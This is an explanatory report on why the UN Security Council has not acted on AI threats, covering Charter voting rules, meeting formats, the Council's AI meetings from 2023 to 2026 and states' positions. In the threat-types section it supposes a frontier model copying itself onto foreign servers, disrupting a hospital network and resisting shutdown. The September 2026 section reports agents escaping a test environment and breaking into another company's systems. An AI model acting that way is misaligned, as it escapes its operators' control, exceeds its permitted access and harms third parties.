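# Obstacles to UN Security Council action on threats from artificial intelligence

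## How the Security Council decides, and what an AI threat would be

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members, and its decisions bind every UN member state. Governments have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) there repeatedly since July 2023, but as of December 2026 the Council has adopted no resolution devoted to the subject. Some of the reasons are political, such as the veto and the rivalry among the states that hold it. Others are operational, because the Council has little technical knowledge to draw on and would struggle to prove who caused an AI incident. There are also bureaucratic reasons, such as the lack of a standing place for AI on the Council's agenda. The Council's rules determine where each obstacle arises.

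### Members and votes

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, sets the Security Council's basic rules. The Council has five permanent members (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. Each of the fifteen members has one vote, but only the P5 have a veto.

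Under Article 27 of the Charter, the Council can decide "procedural matters" with any nine votes. All other decisions, which diplomats call substantive, need nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the P5. A veto is a vote against by a permanent member that defeats a substantive draft with at least nine votes in favour. The great powers made this power a condition of founding the UN, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation in New York. They wanted no decision on peace and security to pass without their support, or at least their acquiescence.

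Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long treated an abstention as meeting that requirement. In 2020 it adopted resolution 2504 with one permanent member voting yes and the other four abstaining, a split that had last occurred in 1973, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on Council practice. A draft also needs nine votes in favor, so any seven members can block it by abstaining, even without a veto.

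The UN Charter sets one limit on the veto. When the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, a member that is a party to the dispute must abstain. This rule is no longer followed in practice. Security Council Report dates the last such abstention to June 1960 and notes that permanent members are reluctant to revive a rule that could later deprive them of their own veto. The rule never applied to Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force. A permanent member accused of an AI-enabled attack could therefore expect to vote on its own case.

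The decision to hold a meeting, by contrast, is procedural. In the early years members often fought over whether a question was procedural or substantive, and voted on that "preliminary question" first. Practice has since settled that adding an agenda item, convening a meeting and inviting a speaker are all procedural. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended that creating subsidiary bodies, such as committees and panels, should also count as procedural, but the Council did not act on the recommendation.

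These votes can be hard to win even without a veto. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), the Council held twelve procedural votes between December 2014 and February 2020. Six of the proposals failed, and four passed with the minimum nine votes. A permanent member cannot keep a subject off the agenda alone, but it needs only six other members to withhold their support.

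### Three types of text

A resolution is the strongest text the Council can adopt. Council members vote on resolutions in public under Article 27, and use them to impose sanctions, send peacekeepers or authorise force. UN members have agreed, in Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is usually read as binding, and one in which it "calls upon" states as a recommendation. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that whether a paragraph is binding depends in each case on its wording, the debate and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked.

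A presidential statement also counts as a formal decision, but all fifteen members have to accept its text before the Council's president issues it at a public meeting. A press statement also needs unanimous agreement but does not count as a decision. Members use press statements to react quickly, typically to a terrorist attack, and can issue one on a matter that is not on the agenda.

A binding resolution can pass over the objections of up to six elected members if no permanent member votes against it, but a single elected member can block a press statement, which has no legal force. Settling for a weaker text therefore makes agreement easier only if the members who object accept the weaker wording.

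One or more members, called "penholders", draft the text and run the negotiation. Near the end they put the draft under a "silence procedure", which means the text stands as agreed if no other member objects within a set period. Under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the members' own compilation of working methods, any member may be a penholder on any subject, and penholders should try to allow at least 24 hours of silence for a draft resolution. As of 2019, though, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were the penholders for most country situations and some of the general themes.

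### From a letter to sanctions

The full process under the Charter has five steps: a request, a meeting, an investigation, a finding that peace is under threat, and measures. The Council can skip some of them and does not have to name the article it is acting under.

Most requests come from governments. Under Article 35, any UN member may write to the Council about a dispute, or about a situation that might lead to international friction. The General Assembly can also alert the Council to a danger, as can the Secretary-General under Article 99. The Procedure of the UN Security Council describes past Secretaries-General as having formally used Article 99 "sparingly and with caution". Companies, scientists and campaign groups have no equivalent right, so an engineer who believed an AI system endangered other countries would have to persuade a government or the Secretary-General to alert the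 Council.

Many letters to the Council are only meant for the record. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) examines letters about cyber incidents, including a September 2022 letter in which Albania told the Council it had cut diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on its government's computer systems. (Iran denied the charge.) The senders described serious harm and violations of sovereignty, but few invoked Article 39, the provision that can lead to sanctions, and they generally did not ask the Council to meet. In those cases the process stopped at the first step because the complaining state did not pursue it.

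A state that wants a meeting asks the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The president consults the other members and may decline to call the meeting if they disagree. If the meeting goes ahead and a member objects to the agenda, the Council decides the matter by a procedural vote. The state holding the presidency can also usually add an event of its choice to the month's programme, which is how new subjects tend to reach the Council.

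Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute or situation to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council used the article openly in 1946, when it sent a commission to examine incidents on Greece's frontiers, and has since tended to rely on it without saying so. In 2015, it set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team's job was similar to what an AI investigation would involve, since it combined laboratory work with a highly contentious political question about responsibility. Decisions to investigate are substantive, so the veto applies.

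The fourth step is the Article 39 determination, where the Council finds a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Any of the three gives the Council the same powers. Aggression is the gravest, and Security Council Report counted only four cases of it up to 2019. "Threat to the peace" is the most flexible, and the Council has extended it from wars between states to terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and pandemics. The determination is a political judgement with no fixed legal test, and members disagree about whether AI could qualify.

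After such a finding, the Council can act under Chapter VII. It may first call on the parties to comply with provisional measures under Article 40 to keep the situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including interrupting trade, transport and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Some lawyers read that last phrase as covering digital networks. In practice, the Council mostly uses Article 41 for sanctions. Every new sanctions regime since 2004 has targeted particular people, organisations or goods through travel bans, asset freezes and embargoes on arms or sensitive technology. If the Council considers Article 41 measures inadequate, it may authorise military force under Article 42.

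### Meeting formats

The Council meets in several formats, and members often argue about the format when they cannot agree on the substance. The most public is the open debate, in which any UN member may ask to speak. In a "debate", states outside the Council may take part only if they have a direct stake or a special interest. In a briefing, a UN official or an invited expert speaks first, and Council members then make statements. The Council also holds public meetings to vote on texts, which its calendar calls "adoptions", and occasionally meets in private, without press or public.

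The Council also meets informally. In closed consultations, the fifteen members talk without an official record, and under the last item, "other matters" or "any other business", a member can raise something that is not on the agenda. An informal interactive dialogue is also closed, but members can invite outside states, organisations or experts and question them. A single member can call an Arria-formula meeting without the others' consent. Members may stay away, and they take no decisions there. The format is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, who in 1992 wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest describe the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. No existing format allowed for that, so Arria invited them to coffee in the delegates' lounge.

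Most of the Security Council's public meetings are briefings. In April 2024 it held 29 public meetings, of which 22 were briefings and two were open debates (UN Security Council, 2024). Members discussed one issue under "any other business". The Council produced one resolution and five press statements that month.

A 2020 cyber case shows how the choice of meeting format can matter. In February, Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack in October 2019 on its government institutions, courts, media and businesses. According to Security Council Report, members considered an open briefing but chose to discuss the attack privately under "any other business", given the scale of the incident and reservations about meeting in public. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised it there in March, then told reporters outside that Russian military intelligence was responsible.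 Russia rejected the accusation, and the discussion produced no formal outcome.

Lebanon got further in September 2024, after communication devices exploded across the country, killing and injuring many civilians. It asked for an emergency meeting, Algeria pressed the request as a Council member, and the Council met formally within days. The meeting was held under an existing agenda item, the situation in the Middle East, so nobody had to win agreement for a new one.

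### Four kinds of AI threat

Neither of those was an AI incident, and it is not obvious what would count as one. States have not agreed on a definition of AI. The UN generally uses the term for systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level people associate with human intelligence. When leaders discussed AI in the Council in September 2025, Newsday reported, they urged caution about AI "in nefarious hands" and about its military use. Malicious use and military use are two of the four kinds of threat worth distinguishing. The examples that follow are invented.

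The first kind of threat comes from military use of AI, which armed forces already build into targeting and decision support. For example, an air force's software could mark a clinic as an enemy command post, and an officer with a minute to decide could approve the strike. Many of these systems are opaque, so investigators might never learn why the software marked the clinic.

Another threat is misuse by armed groups or criminals. AI could give a small group abilities that once required a state or a trained team. For example, an armed group with no biologists might use a model to work out how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Governments have warned that AI could reduce the cost and expertise such a project requires.

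States can also use AI in cyber operations against each other. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out that machine learning can automate the search for weaknesses in software, which lets attackers find and exploit more of them. An intelligence service might use such a tool on the control systems of a neighbour's power grid and cause a blackout during a border dispute.

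The last kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a company might be testing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, when the model copies itself onto servers in other countries. It then disrupts a hospital network there, and the company's staff cannot shut it down. UN advisory bodies have raised such scenarios, including systems that nobody can attribute to a person, company or state any longer.

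The Council's process suits some of these four better than others. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the founders designed the Council for identifiable actors and attributable conduct. A military strike or a state's cyber operation fits this best, once someone has established who was behind it. Misuse by an armed group resembles terrorism, which the Council has handled for decades. Loss of control fits worst, because no government meant any harm and the company responsible is not a UN member. On the first day, a blackout caused by a hostile state could look like one caused by extortionists or a runaway system, and the Council would have to decide whether to meet before anyone knew the cause.

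### Where the obstacles bite

The obstacles to Council action are political, operational or bureaucratic. Members could remove the political obstacles by changing their minds. The operational obstacles would remain even if all fifteen members wanted to act. The bureaucratic obstacles come from how the UN organises and pays for its work.

The basic political obstacle is that members disagree about what the Council's role should be. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) found them divided on this question, though more aware of AI's effects on peace and security. The NYU Center on International Cooperation lists five practical gaps, including access to expertise, attribution (establishing who carried out an act and whether a state is legally responsible) and the unclear application of Article 39. Most of these look operational or bureaucratic, but the Center concludes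 that the Council largely has the machinery it needs and lacks the political will to adapt it. The groups overlap, since political disagreement helps to keep open bureaucratic gaps such as the missing agenda item.

| Kind | Obstacle | Step at which it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Dispute over whether AI is the Council's business | Meeting, where seven members can block a procedural vote, and again at the Article 39 determination |
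| Political | Veto | Investigation, Article 39 determination and measures |
| Political | Rivalry among the P5 | Negotiation of any text, including a press statement |
| Operational | Thin technical knowledge | Request, when someone has to recognise the danger, and investigation |
| Operational | Difficulty of attribution | Between the investigation and the Article 39 determination |
| Operational | Weak means of enforcement | Measures under Articles 41 and 42 |
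| Bureaucratic | No standing agenda item or regular reports on AI | Request and meeting, which depend on a willing member each time |
| Bureaucratic | AI work scattered across UN bodies | Before the request, when no single body is responsible for warning the Council |
| Bureaucratic | Little money | Investigation and the monitoring of sanctions, since the General Assembly controls the UN budget |

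## What the Council has done about AI, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and November 2026, the Security Council held at least eight meetings about AI, five of them formal. It adopted no resolution on AI in that time, and none of the eight meetings is known to have led to a weaker text on AI, such as a presidential statement. The last of the eight was about new technology in general, but Secretary-General António Guterres spoke mostly about AI.

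| Date | Convener | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| 19 December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | AI and the maintenance of peace and security |
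| 4 April 2025 | Greece, with France and South Korea | Arria-formula meeting | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for peace and security |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Held during France's presidency | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Ministerial briefing | Safety risks of frontier AI |
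| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | High-level open debate | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change |

### The first five meetings

The United Kingdom organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI, a general introduction to the subject, during its July 2023 presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Guterres briefed the members, along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AI had no agenda item, so the British held the meeting under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a catch-all item that the United States and South Korea later used too. Using an existing item probably spared all three countries an argument over adding a new one.

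In December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation. Their terms as elected members ended less than two weeks later, so neither could follow up from within the Council.

The next formal meeting came in December 2024, 17 months after the first. The United States convened it a month before the Biden administration left office, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. The briefers included Yann LeCun, from Meta's AI research team, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

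In April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea held a second Arria-formula meeting, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors from outside the Council. Its title referred to "harnessing" AI for peace and security, so the emphasis had shifted somewhat from dangers to uses.

South Korea then made AI the main event of its September 2025 presidency. In late August it was planning a briefing, but by the eve of the meeting it had changed the format to an open debate, the Council's first on AI. This let states outside the Council, such as Singapore and Mexico, take part, and the meeting ran into two further days. A United Nations transcript shows that South Korea had circulated a concept paper setting out the purpose of the meeting only six days beforehand.

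President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate, and other heads of state and government attended. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed three briefers: Guterres, Yejin Choi of Stanford and, by video, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks. UN News' *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) reported a warning to the meeting that the window for shaping AI was closing and that leaders had to act "without delay". The next known Council meeting on AI took place almost a year later.

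Four states issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. They spoke only for themselves, so the statement did not need the other members' agreement or commit those members to anything.

### The September 2026 meetings

The Council returned to AI on 2 September 2026 with a closed informal interactive dialogue on how AI could help to prevent and resolve conflicts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation considers this a less contested starting point than rules on military AI, which the permanent members developing such systems are likely to resist.

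Three weeks later, France used its presidency to convene the Council's first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). World leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, where 128 of the 194 speeches that week mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

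Four people briefed the Council. Bengio returned, now as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body the General Assembly created in 2025. The other three run AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounted on the day of the meeting how, in July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

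Company staff had spoken at Council meetings before, and representatives of Facebook, TikTok and Twitter, for example, attended a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech in 2021. But at the 2026 briefing, the heads of two of the companies building the most capable models warned about their own products. "If managed poorly, I even believe that AI could be a risk to humanity", Amodei said, as reported in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

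France had called a ministerial meeting, but two of the five permanent members, China and Russia, took part below that level. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired, and the British foreign secretary spoke. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. China's ambassador and a deputy Russian ambassador spoke for their countries, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language dispatch from the Xinhua news agency.

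### What the briefers asked for

All four briefers wanted a better system for reporting AI incidents, judging by Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted fast, accurate reports and a scheme for classifying them. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and Delangue called for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure.

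Altman suggested secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that people around the world could learn from them. These proposals could conflict, since a full trace of a successful attack might also help other attackers.

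Altman and Amodei also agreed in part on testing. Altman called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Amodei wanted all countries to test models in the same way for misuse and loss of control, and asked for evaluation and verification systems so that states could check whether others were keeping their commitments.

The briefers disagreed more about how much to restrict development. Amodei favoured starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He went further than Amodei and Altman, calling for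 licensing of frontier AI and for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

Delangue thought the biggest risk was instead an imbalance of power, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio had just told the meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent", but Delangue warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive decisions.

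Most of these requests were not specific to the Security Council. National governments could license AI companies, and states could agree on testing standards in many forums. Incident reporting is perhaps the closest fit, because the Council could pass a binding resolution requiring every UN member to report. In Xinhua's account, however, none of the four asked for such a resolution or suggested sending the reports to the Council.

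Xinhua did not report any adopted text either, and by December the Council still had no resolution on AI. Briefings often end without an adopted text. But when Switzerland convened a briefing on scientific developments in October 2024, the Council adopted a presidential statement the same day because Switzerland had already negotiated the wording.

### The November 2026 debate

Latvia took over the Council presidency for the first time in November 2026. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs named two priorities for the month in *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026): Ukraine, and the challenges and opportunities of new technologies. On 24 November the Council held a high-level open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. President Edgars Rinkēvičs spoke for Latvia, and his office published the speech as *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča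 paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā* (2026).

Guterres described three risks to peace from unregulated AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The first was that armed forces were using AI to select targets and giving weapons more autonomy. The second was that AI was spreading falsehoods, and parties cannot make peace if they cannot agree on what is real. The third was an uncontrolled race between companies and between states, which was already causing tension over minerals, energy and water.

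He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with independent oversight, and said the companies had to be accountable too. He did not ask the Council to build any of this, and pointed instead to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country. He said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilising international peace.

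Guterres also repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Around 100 countries had tried and failed to start such negotiations in Geneva the week before, according to a UN News report republished by Global Issues (*Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Xinhua reported no outcome in its story on the debate.

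A smaller meeting on 18 November may matter more. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, made up of Council members' specialists, met for the first time that day. Security Council Report had recommended a group of that name in March 2026, arguing that interested members could set one up without a resolution or every member's agreement. The group cannot adopt anything on the Council's behalf, but it could keep specialists meeting between debates, which nothing in the Council's earlier work on AI had done.

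### How many meetings, and how many texts

The Council's meetings on AI are part of a longer series on technology. Security Council Report counted 23 such meetings between November 2016 and September 2025. Nine were formal and 14 were informal, of which 13 were Arria-formula meetings and one was an informal interactive dialogue about drones. It attributes the high share of informal meetings partly to the political sensitivity of subjects such as cyberattacks.

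At least four meetings should be added to that count. Security Council Report's *Technologies* announced one of them, an Arria-formula meeting on the risks of satellites in low orbit that Russia had scheduled for 29 December 2025. The other three are the AI meetings of autumn 2026. The total is then at least 27 meetings, 16 of them informal. It would rise to 28 if an open debate in October 2026 on drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks at sea, which Global Issues also covered, were counted as a meeting about technology rather than shipping.

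Three of the 11 technology meetings held up to the end of 2022 were formal, compared with six of the 12 held from 2023 to September 2025. The share was higher for meetings on AI, with five out of eight held formally.

AI meetings have also become more frequent, with two in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and three in the autumn of 2026. Their subject has changed even more, from a general introduction to AI to questions, three years later, about how companies could keep control of it. The rank of attendees has changed less, since a US secretary of state already chaired the 2024 meeting.

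The number of texts has barely increased. Security Council Report found only one that dealt with technology as a subject in its own right, the Swiss presidential statement of October 2024. In it, members committed to taking scientific advances into account "more systematically", where appropriate and within the Council's mandate. The statement covers science in general rather than AI, and members removed its more practical provisions during negotiations. As of December 2026, it still appears to be the only such text.

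The Council has been more productive when technology comes up as part of another subject. In August 2021 India held an open debate on technology in peacekeeping, and the Council adopted a presidential statement the same day on how technology could help UN missions. Security Council Report classes the statement as a peacekeeping text. This statement and the Swiss one both present technology partly as an aid to the UN's own work, which may be why all fifteen members could accept them.

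The Council has said more about technology in its counter-terrorism work than in any other area. In resolution 1373 of 2001, it called on states to share information about terrorist groups' use of communications technology. In a 2024 sanctions resolution, it expressed concern about terrorists using "new and emerging technologies" to recruit, raise money and plan attacks. But agreement has become harder even on terrorism. According to Global Issues, members were preparing in September 2026 to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks over naming particular groups and over new language on technology.

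### How much depends on the presidency

The Council has held five formal meetings on AI, each convened by the state that held the presidency that month. Security Council Report attributes this to the lack of an agenda item or regular reporting cycle on AI. If the Secretary-General had to report on AI every six months, the Council would have a reason to meet regardless of which state held the presidency. Without such a requirement, the gaps between formal meetings have ranged from two to 17 months.

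The Council can hold fewer meetings on technology after an interested elected member leaves. Estonia, which sat on the Council in 2020 and 2021, led or co-organised five of the eight technology meetings held in those years. The Council held only one in 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine took up much of the Council's time that year, so Estonia's departure is probably only part of the explanation. South Korea played a similar role in 2024 and 2025, when it led or co-organised four of the ten meetings, including open debates on cyber threats and on AI during its two presidencies. Its term ended in December 2025.

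Permanent members keep their seats, but their approach to AI can change with their governments. The United States convened the AI briefing of December 2024 under President Biden. In September 2026, under President Trump, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". All five permanent members have shown interest in technology, each organising or announcing at least one meeting on it. China, for instance, led one on emerging technologies in 2021. However, each can choose the aspect that suits it, and the next Council president has no obligation to continue the discussion.

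Latvia now faces this problem. It will be on the Council until the end of 2027, but the presidency rotates monthly among the fifteen members, so its next turn would come in early 2028. Any formal follow-up to the November debate before Latvia's term ends will have to take place under another member's presidency.

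## What governments want the Council to do about AI

Well before Latvia's presidency, its foreign minister, Baiba Braže, promised to bring AI forward "as an urgent issue of peace and security". She was speaking in South Korea's open debate in September 2025, three months before Latvia joined the Council. Her statement is in the second part of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an automatic transcript that may contain small errors in wording.

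Russia and the United States disagree with Latvia for different reasons. Russia objects to the Council dealing with AI, but says it would accept international agreements on AI made elsewhere. The United States under President Trump has been willing to discuss AI in the Council, but objects to international control of AI in any forum. Moving the subject to the General Assembly would therefore address Russia's objection but not the American one.

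### Governments that want a larger role

Slovenia, an elected member in 2024 and 2025, made one of the fullest cases for action. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, argued in the first part of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) that AI's effect on peace "requires action by the Security Council". She asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General and for AI-related risks to be on the agenda, to help protect civilians, humanitarian aid and UN staff. Slovenia was also willing to have the Council recognise that international law and ethical principles must guide decisions on AI. Other members might find this fairly easy to accept, because it would mostly restate law that already binds states.

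Nine months earlier, Slovenia had asked for less. According to the UN Security Council's official record of the American briefing, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), Slovenia wanted members to raise AI within existing mandates and agenda items. It called the Council's role "complementary" to work in the General Assembly. It also cited reports that AI was helping to select targets in densely populated parts of Gaza, and said the risks were therefore not "speculative or distant".

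The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, told the UN Security Council that it had once risen to meet the challenges of nuclear weapons and peacekeeping, and that "now it must rise to govern the age of AI". He did not explain what governing AI would involve. He also warned that "malign actors" were racing ahead, and said that states like Greece had to invest in defensive uses of AI, always with human oversight. Greece therefore wants the Council to govern AI but does not intend to wait for that before investing in military AI.

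South Korea also wanted the Council to adapt. President Lee Jae Myung said it had already responded to terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics and should now "seek new collective responses" to AI. He thought reversing technological progress was unrealistic, and wanted countries to cooperate for everyone's benefit while competing for national interest. At the 2024 briefing, nearly two years before the Council held a meeting on loss of control, South Korea's ambassador had told it that future dangers could come from people abusing AI and also "from AI being out of human control".

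Denmark was more interested in what AI could do for the UN. It described software that would combine data from satellites, drones and sensors to track troops and vehicles near a ceasefire line, then alert UN staff automatically so they would not have to wait for manual reports. It also suggested using AI to monitor sanctions. Denmark welcomed the Council's engagement and supported "a cohesive global framework" for AI, but did not ask the Council to write one. The five Nordic countries, speaking through Iceland, went a little further and said the Council should support efforts to regulate AI.

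France has probably changed its position more than any other permanent member that favours Council action. In 2024 it suggested including AI in discussions of peacekeeping and using it to monitor sanctions. In 2025 it told the Council that it had "a specific role to play", provided it added to work elsewhere and kept to matters such as conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding. A year later France convened the meeting on frontier AI. A company losing control of its own model does not obviously fall under any of those headings, so France appears to have widened its view of what belongs in the Council.

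The United Kingdom was the first country to bring AI to the Council, but it has said little about what the Council should do about it. In September 2025 the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warned of new chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation and unintended escalation. His answer was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. He pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, neither of which belongs to the Council. Britain seems to use the Council mainly to draw attention to AI, and to do most of its practical work elsewhere.

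Switzerland made perhaps the best argument for involving the Council. In the final weeks of its term as an elected member, it told the Council that the countries at the forefront of AI sit there and "have a special responsibility". A rule that both the United States and China accepted in the Council would cover the companies building the most capable models, but both countries are permanent members and either can veto such a rule.

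### The boldest requests

Several elected members had more specific ideas than Britain or France. Guyana told the UN Security Council in 2025 that parties to conflicts were already using AI to evade sanctions, and that the Council could use it to catch them. Panama wanted the Council to promote standards for independent auditing of AI systems. Somalia asked for guidelines on the ethical use of AI in peacekeeping and security operations, along with regular assessments of emerging threats.

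States without a seat on the Council went further still. Guatemala suggested that the Council consider "red lines" for AI development, such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems making themselves more capable), autonomous replication, and help with building weapons of mass destruction. Lithuania proposed targeted sanctions against those who misuse AI to threaten peace. Singapore wanted members to take "a broader view" of what counts as a threat, because an AI incident could lead two states to misread each other and start a conflict. It said the Council might have to coordinate the response in such a case.

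In the final part of the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Malaysia urged the Council to examine the regulation of military AI and "punish its abuse". It also called for immediate action against Israel over its use of AI in Gaza. Israel complained that some delegations had politicised the debate. It argued that technology is neutral, that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war, and that states should be cautious about restricting it.

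These governments could easily ask for this because they would not have had to negotiate the text or vote on it. None of the five permanent members proposed a binding measure in that debate. Nearly everyone described the Council's role as important, but states outside the Council requested much more than the permanent members offered.

The elected members most in favour of a larger role for the Council are also leaving. Slovenia and South Korea have already left, and the terms of Denmark and Greece end on 31 December 2026. Latvia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) remain. The DRC told the Council in 2025 that the war on its territory was partly a struggle for minerals used in AI hardware, and asked for a digital system to trace them.

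### The Secretary-General

Guterres has consistently wanted international control of AI, but has asked for most of it outside the Council. In July 2023 he welcomed calls from some states for a new UN body to help govern AI. By December 2024, according to the UN Security Council record, he was focusing on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. He told Council members to "lead by example" and prevent competition over new technology from destabilising peace.

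In September 2025 he made more detailed requests, telling the UN Security Council that humans had to keep control over every use of force, including any decision to use nuclear weapons. He wanted legal reviews and clear human accountability for military AI, protection against AI-generated deception in conflicts, and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Following his report to the General Assembly, he also recommended that states set up a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

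He also repeated his call for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline states are now almost certain to miss.

On 23 November 2026, the day before Latvia's debate, Guterres set another deadline, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to press governments to meet the deadline. He addressed the call to countries in general, and in practice he has looked to the wider UN membership for rules while asking the Council for restraint and attention.

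### Russia's objection to the forum

Russia has argued at successive meetings that the UN Security Council is not "the appropriate platform for addressing AI as a subject", as its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, put it in December 2024. His reason was that AI is a global issue and the Council has only fifteen members. He also pointed out that the Council was not part of the plan for how the UN would handle AI, which world leaders had agreed a few months earlier at the organisation's Summit of the Future.

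In September 2025 Russia told the UN Security Council that it could not see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fitted the Council's mandate to maintain international peace and security. It also complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" among the members. It argued that these states might use the Council to protect their technological lead and present their own standards as universal.

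Russia prefers to discuss AI in specialised forums open to every state. For cyberattacks involving AI, it named the UN's new permanent mechanism on the security of information technology. For autonomous weapons, it named a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. It also mentioned the UN Disarmament Commission. Russia said these bodies had yet to agree on basic terminology, so taking the subject to the Council would be "at the very least premature".

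This reflects distrust of whoever writes the rules. Western governments often speak of "responsible" military AI, and Russia asked who would decide what counted as responsible. It complained that most developing countries were not invited to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and regarded the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Paris in 2025 as similarly exclusive. In 2024 Nebenzia told the UN Security Council that the United States habitually imposed rules on others while exempting itself. Eight days earlier, the United States had blacklisted four Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which had beaten a Google team in a facial-recognition contest.

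Russia does see dangers in AI. It told the UN Security Council in 2025 that no one fully understood the risks, and that a race to build AI without making it safe could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". It asked the other members not to read its objection to the Council as an objection to the UN. It supports a coordinating role for the UN and has welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It wants agreements among all states, negotiated on equal terms and with governments in the lead.

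The complaint that the West is overrepresented has some basis. In September 2025, European Union states held four of the fifteen seats (Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia), or 27 per cent, while making up only 14 per cent of the UN's members. But Russia can veto any resolution, so Western members cannot use the Council to impose binding rules on it. The complaint is stronger when made for the 178 UN members that have no seat.

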